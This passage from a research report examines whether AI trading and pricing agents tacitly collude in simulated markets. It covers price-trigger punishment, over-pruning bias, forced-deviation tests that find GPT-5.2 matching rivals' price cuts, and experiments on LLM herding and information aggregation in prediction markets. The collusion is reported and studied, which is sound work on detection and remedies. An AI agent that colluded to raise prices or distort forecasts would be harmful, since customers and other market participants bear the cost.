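- Liquidity, which is high if an extra noise order barely changes the market maker's position.
- Mispricing, the gap between an asset's value and its average price given that value.

With ξ at 500 and very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), the profit index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Whichever mechanism produced the collusion, more of it went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. If both traders held back equally, an index of 0.75 implies that the price moved about 58% of the way to the true value, compared with 67% under competition.

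Who lost money depended on how noisy the market was. In the low-noise setting, each learner earned about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. When the standard deviation of noise was 100, the learners earned the same amount, but noise traders lost 20 and the insensitive investors lost 88. At a standard deviation of 250, noise traders lost about 125 and the insensitive investors made a small profit. Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, since competing traders would have earned about 49 each in the first two settings.

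### Punishment after an unusual price

Traders who can't see each other's orders can still watch the price. In a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984, everyone holds back until the price moves further than the news justifies, then trades at the competitive level for a while as punishment.

Dou and colleagues tested trained agents for this behaviour by adding a surprise order from the noise traders. A shock equal to 0.25% of a typical informed order produced no reaction. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade harder in the next period, and by similar amounts, which is what a trigger would produce. A weaker reaction continued for one more period. No agent had deviated in this test, but because the agents reacted only to the price, the surprise order set off the same punishment as a deviation would.

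The researchers then forced one agent to place a larger order. That agent gained in that period at its rival's expense, and in the next period both traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, the profit index fell to zero. This is the paper's best evidence because it shows that the high profits depended on the agents' ability to monitor the price.

The agents reached this pattern by trial and error. Early in training, both ordered at random, and large orders did well against a random rival, so both agents settled on large orders. The price then began to follow the news closely, and the estimated value of large orders fell. Through occasional random trials, the agents learned that small orders earned more after a period of only moderate price movement. Small orders kept the next price movement moderate too, so the habit reinforced itself. After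 a strong price movement, large orders were still the better choice, so the agents kept placing them, and this served as the punishment.

Price triggers work only if traders can distinguish a larger order from noise. When news is of typical size (v = 1) and ξ is 500, a trader who stops holding back adds about 62 units to the total order. That increase is unmistakable when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but at a standard deviation of 100, noise alone produces a bigger push in the same direction about a quarter of the time. In the experiment, price triggers dominated up to a standard deviation of about 3 and had almost vanished at the highest noise levels.

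Price triggers require an inefficient price as well as low noise. In Kyle's original market, when noise halves, the market maker infers twice as much from each order and doubles λ, and informed traders respond by halving their orders. A trader who stops holding back therefore always adds about 0.27 standard deviations of the noise to total orders, so lower noise doesn't make the deviation easier to detect. Information-insensitive investors change this by keeping λ nearly fixed. With ξ at only 5, Dou and colleagues found no price triggers at either low or high noise.

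### How bad luck removes a large order

Profits stayed above the competitive level in the noisy markets too, but the agents no longer punished each other. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively, it gained and its rival lost, but the rival kept trading as before. Dou and colleagues attribute the restraint to over-pruning bias, in which agents permanently drop aggressive orders after bad luck makes those orders look unprofitable.

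The two-trader example from the table shows how. Suppose v = 1, the rival orders 0.53, and a Q-learner is choosing between a large order of 0.80 and a small one of 0.53. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner ignores future profits and that each result counts for a tenth of its new estimate.

1. The agent's estimates start out correct, at 0.298 for the large order and 0.265 for the small one, so it places the large order.
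2. Noise traders happen to buy 3 units in the same period. The price jumps to 2.04, and the agent loses 0.83.
3. Its estimate for the large order drops to 0.9 × 0.298 − 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.186.
4. The small order now looks better, so the agent switches to it. A Q-learner updates only the order it has just used, and the figure of 0.186 stays where it is.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold 3 units instead, the estimate for the large order would have risen to 0.411. The agent would have kept placing that order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down.

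The large order can return if the agent tries it at random, but random trials are designed to die out. It can also return if bad luck drags the small order's estimate below 0.186. This is less likely than bad luck removing the large order, because a unit of noise changes the profit on the small order by 0.25 and on the large one by 0.375. Each time the large order returns, another unlucky draw can remove it at a still lower estimate, until the small order's estimate never falls below it. In the experiment, a new result counted for only a hundredth of the estimate, so removing an order would usually take a run of bad luck, but many such runs occur over millions of training periods.

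Several results fit this account. In the noisy markets, more noise led to higher profits, the reverse of the pattern with price triggers. Changing how much the agents valued future profits made little difference, as expected if no threat was involved. In an earlier draft, the researchers found that profits rose when agents gave more weight to recent results, which makes each unlucky draw more damaging. The effect disappeared when Tran and Yu let agents learn from what other orders would have earned.

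The profit index is weak evidence of collusion, though. The agents could choose only orders between slightly below the cartel level and slightly above the competitive one. Two agents picking at random from that range would score about 0.68, not far below the 0.75 in the low-noise market. The restricted range does not explain the result in that market, because the index fell to zero once the agents could no longer see past prices. In noisy markets, an agent that had learned almost nothing would look much like a cartel member.

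Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". At intermediate noise levels, the price is too noisy to monitor but not noisy enough to spoil learning. He and his co-authors call the low-noise behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise behaviour "artificial stupidity". In this report's terms, only the first is tacit collusion, while the second is a cartel-like outcome.

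### Why identical algorithms matter

Over-pruning raises a trader's profit only if every trader does it. In the two-trader example, an agent that has ruled out large orders earns 0.265 against a rival with the same bias. It earns 0.199 against an unbiased rival, which would order 0.80. That is less than the 0.236 it would earn under full competition. One better-designed competitor therefore takes most of the benefit and brings the price closer to the truth.

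In the main experiments, every trader used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues call this uniformity "instrumental, though not necessary" for both kinds of collusion, and argue it is realistic because trading firms often build on similar underlying models. A common model supplier could then align its customers' behaviour without them contacting each other. Aldridge points out that a well-designed market can produce accurate prices from naive traders, but only if their errors are independent. Agents trained on similar data may make the same errors.

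Dou and colleagues let trading agents choose how much weight to give recent results, where a lower weight means slower but more accurate learning. The agents tended to settle on cruder learning, even though any one of them could have gained by switching to more accurate learning on its own. This result is hard to extend to real firms because the simulated agents could adjust only one setting, whereas a firm can hire people to notice that its program is missing profitable trades.

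### Objections and replies

Aaron Brown rejects the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), arguing that it means a secret agreement and that the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would under competition when each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Goldstein adds that regulators look for communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without them, and that this reasoning may fail for algorithms.

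Brown's objection has more force against over-pruning than against price triggers. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the definition that Calvano and colleagues used, which requires punishment. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium*, a 2024 study of two learning traders, found a similar result. Profits were above the competitive level, but the researchers did not call the outcome tacit collusion because the traders' reactions were too ambiguous to count as punishment. The label makes no difference to the error for someone reading the price as a forecast, but it matters for the remedy. Limiting what algorithms can remember might stop price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

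Another objection is that Q-learning is too simple to represent modern trading systems. Dou and colleagues reply that much of reinforcement learning builds on it, and that any learner that favours what has worked so far will revisit lucky choices more often than unlucky ones. This is a fair reason to look for over-pruning in other systems, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be. The bias is much smaller in a program that stores its past trades and re-evaluates them than in one that keeps a single number for each order.

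More sophisticated learners may also find other ways to coordinate. Goldstein describes follow-up simulations in which agents could plan ahead. Together they pushed the price beyond the asset's value, then sold to trend-following traders. These agents traded too much on their information, while the simpler ones traded too little.

The settings are also artificial. The simulated market repeats the same situation for millions of periods, with the same few traders and no change in how prices form. Goldstein argues that such results should transfer to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know that it is in an experiment. That answers only part of the worry, because real markets differ from the simulated one even if the algorithm behaves the same way in both. Adding traders weakened collusion even within the simulations, which had at most nine. The researchers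 describe the work as a proof of concept.

### When the market maker learns too

So far the learners have been informed traders, but on an order book the agents that post quotes can learn too. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied market makers that use Q-learning. Dou and colleagues describe that work as a study of how a few such market makers exploit their market power, which on an order book would widen the spread.

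Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, found a different problem, in the price itself rather than the spread. Their model has one market maker, who decides how strongly trades move the price, and one trader, who decides how much to buy or sell. Both own some of the asset and measure their wealth at the current market price, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. The researchers studied a common learning method in which each side keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that raises its expected wealth. They proved that the two sides reach strategies that push the price ever further above the level news alone would justify. This happens without communication, whether the market maker and trader care about the next period or the distant future.

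This mechanism should be much weaker in a prediction market. Every Yes share has a matching No share, and the pair is always worth $1. If Yes rises by ten cents, No falls by ten cents, so traders as a whole do not get richer on paper. Two agents holding Yes shares would still gain on paper from a higher price, but holders of No shares would lose, and settlement would eventually wipe out any paper gain.

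### What a live prediction market has in common with the model

Nobody appears to have run these experiments on event contracts, so the comparison has to go condition by condition.

| In the simulations | On a live prediction market |
|---|---|
| Traders know the asset's exact value and later check the price against it | Settlement reveals only Yes or No, never the true probability |
| The asset expires after one round of orders | Most contracts stay open, so anyone can trade on a price that is still wrong |
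| Two to nine informed traders, with no newcomers | Anyone with an account and some money can enter |
| The same situation repeats millions of times | Questions differ, and every practice trade costs money |

The first row describes a serious obstacle to price triggers. Suppose an agent thinks a merger is 70% likely, and the price climbs to 68 cents. Even if the merger goes through, the agent can't tell whether the news justified 68 cents or a rival had stopped holding back. Heavy trading by people without private information would make monitoring even harder.

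Short-term contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall come closest to the simulated market. They repeat all day, and an agent can estimate the fair price of each from the current price of bitcoin. If price triggers appear on a live exchange, these contracts are a likely place for them.

The LMSR, an automated market maker, moves its price by a fixed formula regardless of what an order reveals, much as information-insensitive investors keep λ fixed in the market where price triggers appeared. But the LMSR also removes the basic reason to hold back, because it pays traders for the whole movement from the starting price to the final one. Two traders who both put the probability at 80% therefore earn the most between them by bringing the price to 80 cents. Buying slowly helps them only if other people keep trading in the meantime.

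Over-pruning can occur without monitoring, and event contracts provide good conditions for it because their payoff is all or nothing, even without noise traders. An agent that correctly values a contract at 80 cents and buys it at 60 will lose its whole stake one time in five, and the larger the order, the larger the loss. A program that learned its order sizes from its own settled bets could easily learn to avoid large orders. If many agents learned in the same way, prices would respond too little to good information.

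A developer can avoid much of this with little effort. Once a contract settles, the developer can work out what every possible order would have earned, not only the one the agent placed. In an LMSR market, the formula gives the exact cost of each alternative. On an exchange, the record of posted offers gives a good estimate for orders small enough not to change how others trade.

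## When AI agents earn cartel-like profits, is anyone punishing cheats?

Most experiments that have tested for punishment of cheats have found none. Tran and Yu built a test for punishment and ran it on Q-learners, small LLMs that they trained, and larger LLMs that they only prompted. Most of the agents with cartel-like results followed a fixed rule that ignored their rivals. The exceptions were Q-learners that set prices, some small LLMs that had trained against a cheating rival, and GPT-5.2.

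### Why profits are not enough

In one example of the problem, Tran and Yu had copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open language model, trade against each other in the Kyle market, the model of informed trading from the previous section. The agent learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value, so when the value was 0.6, it ordered 0.6.

In a market where the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 2, competing traders would order 1.41 times the value and cartel members 1.06 times. The agent's rule therefore looked like a cartel member's, and it earned about 15% more than the competitive profit. When the standard deviation was 1, competing traders would order only 0.71 times the value. A separately trained agent with the same rule looked extremely aggressive in that market and earned 30% of the competitive profit. In the noisier market, the agent also placed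 the same orders when it traded alone.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" collusion if it doesn't. Profits look the same in both cases.

Prices that move together don't prove punishment either. Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by measuring how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price, and found a coefficient of 0.10 for GPT-4 under the instructions that produced the highest prices. Tran and Yu repeated the calculation for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it to care only about the current period. The coefficient was 0.21, although an agent with that goal has no reason to punish anyone. It can follow a rival's price cut simply because its own most profitable price falls when a competitor charges less. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM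 Pricing Agents* (2026) relies on the same kind of regression for agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1, so its evidence of punishment has the same weakness. Fish and colleagues' other experiment, which planted worries about price wars in the agents' notes, avoids this problem, but it measured whether agents fear retaliation, not whether a rival would retaliate.

### How the forced-deviation test works

The test makes an agent cheat and watches what its rival does:

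1. Save a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and make a copy of it.
2. In the copy, make one agent deviate for a single period. If both firms charge $1.81, for example, the deviator posts $1.63, a 10% cut.
3. Let the original and the copy run on with the same random draws, so that only the cut separates them.
4. Compare the rival's next price in the two markets. If it posts $1.63 in the copy and $1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, a response of 1. If it posts $1.81 in both, the response is 0.

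A firm may lower its price after a rival's cut just to maximise its current profit, so a response above 0 is not necessarily punishment. When one firm cuts its price by 18 cents from $1.81, the price that maximises the other's current profit falls by about 8 cents, a response of roughly 0.4. Tran and Yu therefore look for a response larger than this, and for a cut that doesn't raise the profit of the firm that made it.

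In the example, with 1,000 customers, the cut raises the deviator's profit from $328 to $367. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period, when the deviator returns to $1.81, the deviator earns only $230 and would have done better not to cheat. Tran and Yu call this enforcement whatever rule produces it, so even a program that blindly copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel.

The researchers checked the test in several ways. Copies with no forced deviation should behave like the original, and models on the researchers' own machines gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls, compared with only 23% to 45% for models accessed through OpenAI's servers. The lower match rate makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them. The researchers also ran placebo tests with agents that could not collude because they traded alone or cared only about the current period. In other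 runs, they changed the scale, for instance by multiplying every price by ten. Agents in a real equilibrium would adjust in proportion, while agents following a fixed rule might not.

Finally, they tried the test on agents they knew would punish. They told pricing agents built on Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a period of competitive pricing, and measured a response of 1.72. Traders with similar instructions also responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total of all orders, random noise kept setting off their punishments, and their response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that no one is punishing in a market where traders cannot see each other's orders.

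### Q-learners enforce prices, up to a point

Q-learners in the pricing game punished cheats. For every dollar the deviator cut from its price, its rival cut $1.30 in the next period, and the deviation lost money.

Q-learners in the Kyle market didn't punish cheats. They traded 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one traded more aggressively, its rivals didn't react, and it gained 23% of a normal period's profit. The learners held back because of over-pruning bias, the tendency to stop placing large orders after bad luck. The threat of punishment can't explain their restraint, because learners that ignored the future held back even more.

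Tran and Yu also tested the low-noise market in which Dou and colleagues had found price triggers. Rivals did respond to the deviation there, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. The deviating agent still gained about 1% of a normal period's profit, so the result only partly supports the earlier finding.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, also challenge the reading of the pricing result. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same game and confirmed that a one-period price cut loses money in 92% of them. Then they froze each agent and calculated the best possible plan against it, which could include undercutting for many periods. That plan raised the deviator's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

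They also doubt that the reaction is a punishment. Their agents, like Tran and Yu's Q-learners, cut prices after a rival *raised* its price. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 combinations of past prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. The researchers also placed trained agents opposite a program that would keep its price high until someone undercut it and then compete forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it.

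These findings are evidence against Q-learners having a general strategy of deterring cheats. The high prices are still partly enforced, because a firm that cuts its price once and then goes back will usually lose money. A more sophisticated plan can make cheating profitable, but it depends on knowing how the rival reacts to every combination of prices. With longer training, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%, although only five pairs had that training.

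### What small language models learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu trained LLMs with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Each model played groups of sessions under the same conditions, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices that had earned more than the group's average. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B in the pricing game. Before training, that model charged over $7 on average for a product that cost $1, and earned 13% of the competitive profit.

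The researchers trained the agent against three kinds of rival. One was a copy of the agent, and another always posted the agent's own previous price. The third charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cheated about half the time by cutting its price by 10% to 25%. After training, they paired each agent with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%.

| Training rival | Price each copy charges | Response to the cut | Deviator's gain, as a share of one period's competitive profit |
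|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | $1.50 | 0.00 | −8% |
| Copies the agent's last price | $2.00 | 0.00 | +39% |
| Cheats (first of nine runs) | $2.00 | 1.00 | −18% |

By training against itself, the agent learned to add a fixed 50 cents to its cost. That happens to be close to the competitive mark-up of 47 cents. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the agent still added 50 cents, although competing firms would have added $4.73. The price cut lost money in this pair only because prices were already near the competitive level.

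The agent learned not to undercut the rival that copied its price. The rival matched any cut one period later, so keeping the price high was most profitable. But this rival never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut, and it ignored one when it played against a copy of itself.

The agent learned to match price cuts by training against a rival that cheated by undercutting the monopoly price. It learned this because matching immediately raised its profit, not because matching deterred the rival, which returned to the monopoly price after each cut whether or not the agent responded. When two copies of the agent competed, however, their matching discouraged both from cheating.

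An agent could stop the rival from cheating for ten periods by responding with a very low price. Such a price war cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but an agent that responded to every cheat this way would have earned 5% more over a 16-period session than one that matched the rival's price. None of the LLMs learned to do this unaided. In each of the nine main runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, and training can only strengthen what a model tries. Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about thirty times as much experience.

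Tran and Yu then forced Qwen3-0.6B to answer with a price war one time in ten. The model learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one, such as early in a session. It is therefore hard to predict from an agent's training results how it will respond to cheating in an unfamiliar situation.

### Same profits, different remedies

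When paired with copies of themselves, the deterred agents and the matching agents both charged $2.00 and earned about 50% more than competing firms would. Their prices almost never moved, so an observer with a complete record of prices and profits could not have told the pairs apart.

The two pairs respond differently when one agent cuts its price to $1.80. With 1,000 customers, the cut earns the deviator an extra $88 in that period in either pair. In the deterred pair, the rival stays at $2.00 and the deviator keeps the gain. In the matching pair, the rival drops to $1.80 in the next period, which costs the deviator $97 if it has gone back to $2.00. The two copies may then keep matching each other's lower price for several more periods.

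The matching agents did not reliably punish price cuts. In seven of the nine runs, the copies kept their price high. A 10% cut lost money in four of those runs, twice only narrowly, and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. Cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable even where the rival matched them, because $2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price.

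How to bring prices down depends on which kind of agent is setting them. The deterred pair's prices stay high only because neither agent tries a cut. A newcomer that undercut them would profit and face no retaliation, and the agents could discover this themselves if they started experimenting again. Matching agents would respond immediately to a newcomer's cut, so a remedy has to weaken that threat, perhaps by delaying when competitors see each other's prices.

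*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes changing how agents learn instead, by adding a penalty to the learning rule so that training cannot settle on an arrangement that depends on threats. The guarantee does not cover high prices that do not depend on threats, such as the deterred pair's. An agent with a fixed habit needs different training or a different prompt.

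Giving Q-learners new partners also lowers prices for a time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with agents whose learning had been switched off, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learners with new partners can rebuild much of their coordination if they keep learning.

### Language models without extra training

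Tran and Yu also tested thirteen LLMs that they prompted but did not train. In the prompts for the trading agents, they described the market and asked for the highest total profit, but did not mention competition, collusion or punishment.

No LLM trader punished a rival unless the researchers had told it to. In the 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, no trader responded significantly to a deviation. Across all 140 tests of LLM traders without such instructions, including trained traders, two responses were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

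Some of these traders still scored like cartel members. When GPT-5.4-nano reasoned before answering, it traded about half as much against one rival as it did alone, slightly less than a cartel member would. But it traded the same amount against two rivals, where a cartel member would have cut back further. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb of halving its trading whenever it had competitors. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level with both one rival and two.

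Among nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. With high reasoning effort and Fish and colleagues' instructions, it matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of the cut. But only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance.

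One of those two sessions settled at $1.81, and GPT-5.2's notes included an instruction to match a rival's lower price. Tran and Yu rebuilt the session with the same notes and history but changed the goal to profit in the current period alone. The model then followed cuts by 0.40, about what short-term profit would justify. This check used only four forced cuts, but it suggests that a single sentence in the instructions can stop the model from punishing price cuts.

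What agents write is a poor guide to whether they punish cheating. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, about four in five messages that discussed a trade proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when its partner stopped cooperating. A regulator can use an agent's notes to decide what to test for, but one who relied on them would accuse many harmless agents.

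### How far the results reach

Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports a similar test on learning agents that bid to supply power in a simulated market. In one of three scenarios, the other agents clearly punished a deviation and then stopped. In another, only some reacted strongly, and in the last there was no clear punishment. Punishment seems to depend on details of the market as well as the algorithm.

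Tran and Yu's samples are also small. Four enforcing runs out of nine are compatible with a true share from 14% to 79%. The trained models are tiny, and each played only about 100,000 periods. GPT-5.2 played eight sessions, and the researchers chose the two cartel-like ones for closer study after seeing the results. They tested no frontier models from companies other than OpenAI and no agents with tools. GPT-5.2's behaviour justifies testing newer models, since it shows that an LLM can learn to punish within a session without special training.

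The forced deviations lasted one period, so the test could miss an agent that tolerates a single deviation but punishes repeated ones. A one-period test can also make a cartel look more stable than it is, as the longer plans against Q-learners show.

Neither simulation includes event contracts. The trading simulation is closer to what a forecasting agent does, and its results suggest that such agents would find it hard to punish each other. GPT-5.2's rule of matching a lower price would suit market makers better, since their quotes are visible.

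Fixed habits are the more likely problem for forecasts. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B agents without explaining it. Twelve of them then charged $1.34 instead of their learned price in at least 90% of periods. Forecasting agents' prompts often include the current market price, which the agents would probably copy even more readily.

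## Do AI traders follow the price or their own information?

LLM agents do both, depending on what they know besides the price. In laboratory markets where every agent holds a private clue, they mostly act on the clue and neglect the information in other traders' orders. When a prompt includes a market price and little other evidence, many models submit a forecast close to that price.

Herding is irrational if a trader follows the crowd even though acting on its own information would earn more, but rational if earlier trades reveal so much that following them is the most profitable choice. Even rational herding can harm a forecast, because a trader that would make the same trade regardless of its own information adds none of that information to the price.

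### How an information cascade starts

Suppose a merger starts with a 50% chance of going through, and a contract pays $1 if it does. Anyone can buy or sell one contract at a fixed price of 50 cents. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get signals that the merger will go through, so they buy. The third gets a signal that it won't.

The third trader can infer from the two purchases that the first two signals were good. A good signal multiplies the odds of a merger by 0.7/0.3, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, so the odds are now

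(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

Despite the bad signal, the third trader should put the chance at 70% and buy at 50 cents. With a good signal, it would have put the chance at 93% and bought as well, so the fourth trader learns nothing from the third purchase and faces the same choice. Every later trader also buys, and their purchases reveal no new information. Economists call this an information cascade.

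If undecided traders follow their own signals, a cascade begins once purchases and sales differ by two. About 16% of cascades go the wrong way, no matter how many traders arrive later. By comparison, a majority vote among 21 traders who each reported their signal would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

The third trader's calculation also assumes that the first two signals were independent. If both buyers ran on the same model and misread the same article, their purchases would reflect only one signal, and the third trader would have no reason to follow them. This is a realistic worry, since *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that agents in its simulated LMSR markets tended to be right or wrong together.

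### Why a moving price usually prevents cascades

In most markets, buying raises the price. Suppose a market maker always sets the price to the probability that past trades imply. The first purchase raises the price to 70 cents and the second raises it to 84. A third trader with a bad signal still puts the chance at 70%, which is below the price, so it sells. With a good signal, it would put the chance at 93% and buy. Its trade depends on its signal again, so everyone watching can tell which signal it had.

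In Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky's standard 1998 model of herding, cascades cannot start if the market maker is uncertain only about the asset's value, but they can if it is also unsure whether there is any news. In that case, it underestimates how much the orders reveal.

For example, suppose the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news, and expects random orders if there is none. Two purchases then raise the price from 50 to 58 cents. A trader with a signal knows that there is news, and that 95% of earlier orders came from other informed traders. Even if its own signal is unfavorable, it should put the chance of a payout at 69% and buy. Such herding is temporary, because continued trading gradually convinces the market maker that there is news, and the price catches up.

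In both kinds of prediction market, the price may not fully adjust to the information behind a trade. In an LMSR market, the price fully reflects a trader's belief only if the trader has enough money to push it that far. On an order book, market makers who expect mostly uninformed orders may adjust their quotes too little. In either case, later traders can have good reason to follow earlier ones.

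### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether LLM agents herd in this kind of market. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Groups of eight traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, using private signals that were right 70% of the time. In every period, each participant said what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, and a computer then picked one participant to trade. The researchers could compare the two answers to see whether a choice depended on the signal.

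Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results across the four models. Each agent saw the price, past trades and its own earlier reasoning. In the first market, the price adjusted fully and following the signal was always best. In the second, the market maker doubted that there was news, so the price moved slowly and herding was sometimes best. The breakdown of human herding comes from a later version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026), *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

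| Choice | People, full adjustment | AI, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | AI, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Ignore the signal when buys equal sales | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
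| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The agents never herded in either market, but people rarely did either. Much of the difference between them comes from people declining to trade.

The agents were overlooking the crowd more than resisting it. In 63% of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone, which gives 70 for a good signal and 30 for a bad one. This rule explains most of the table. In the slow market, the price stayed between 30 and 70 unless purchases and sales differed by at least six, so an agent following the rule would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. In the other market, two purchases took the price to 84. An agent that thought the asset was worth at most 70 would then sell whatever its signal, against the crowd.

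One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 7. In the slow market, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 planned to sell if its signal was bad, but the asset would still have been worth 83.

Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational", but herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the agents' decisions in the slow market. In a third version, with a fixed price, herding would have been more profitable in 38% of decisions, yet the agents followed their signals more than 99% of the time.

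Agents did herd when they were guided towards the most profitable choice. When herding was best, they were told outright that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and which trade to make. With this guidance, agents in the slow market herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. Herding was now the best choice in 82% of decisions, probably because each copied trade lengthened the run for the next agent. Nova Pro still never herded in that market.

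A general instruction to use all available information to maximise the payoff made little difference. The agents could herd when told to, but did not work out for themselves when herding would increase their payoff. A trading firm that supplied this calculation could therefore cause herding that the underlying model would not produce on its own.

The results also depended on the colors used to label the signals. Originally, white meant good and blue meant bad. When Hansen and Lee made red good and green bad, the share of choices that followed the signal in the slow market fell to 51%, and agents herded in about 9% of decisions. Claude 3.5 misread every signal, while Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was largely unaffected. All four are now old, and unlike these agents, a real forecaster is never told exactly how reliable its evidence is.

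### Can agents infer what others know?

To learn from the price, a trader has to infer what the previous trader knew from how they moved it. Some market experiments do not test this. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), for instance, LLM agents priced an asset close to its true value, but they all knew its expected payouts, and none had private information for the others to infer.

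*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this question in LMSR markets with three AI traders each. The contract asked whether a company's profits would exceed a target, and the answer depended on three Yes/No clues, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. No trader could see all three clues, but together the traders always had enough information to settle the answer. The traders took turns for three, six or nine rounds. The prompt told them how various trades would change the price, so they did not have to calculate those effects themselves.

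The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last two columns of the table, a market counts as correct if its final price was within 10 cents of the truth.

| Difficulty | The answer is Yes if | Each trader sees | Median price of the correct answer, January | Correct markets, four strongest January teams | Correct markets, April models |
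|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two clues are Yes | One clue | Near 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are Yes (one is No) | One clue | Near 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes (and they are) | One clue | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes (all three are) | Two clues | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

In the hard market, the first trader sees one Yes and should set the price at 25 cents, since the other two clues are both Yes a quarter of the time. The second trader should infer that the first clue is Yes, because a No would have sent the price to zero. It also has a Yes, so it moves the price to 50 cents. The third trader makes the same inference about the second and moves the price to $1.

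The very hard market requires traders to learn from a price that does not move:

1. The first trader sees that clues two and three are Yes. The answer depends on clue one, so it sets the price at 50 cents. Everyone can infer that it did not see two Nos, because the price would then be zero.
2. The second trader sees that clues one and three are Yes. It cannot tell whether clue two is Yes, so it leaves the price at 50.
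3. The third trader sees that clues one and two are Yes and asks what the second would have done if clue three were No. The second trader would have known that clue two was Yes, since the first had not seen two Nos. With exactly two Yeses, it would have moved the price to 1. It did not, so clue three is Yes, all three are Yes and the answer is No.

Better models made fewer confident errors in the very hard market but were no more likely to find the answer. Across all the January teams, 30% of these markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer, and 38% ended within 10 cents of 50. With the April models, those shares were 10% and 66%. A price of 50 gives readers no information about the answer, though it won't badly mislead them. Each trader's own clues support that price, so markets naturally end there when traders report their private information accurately and learn nothing from one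 another.

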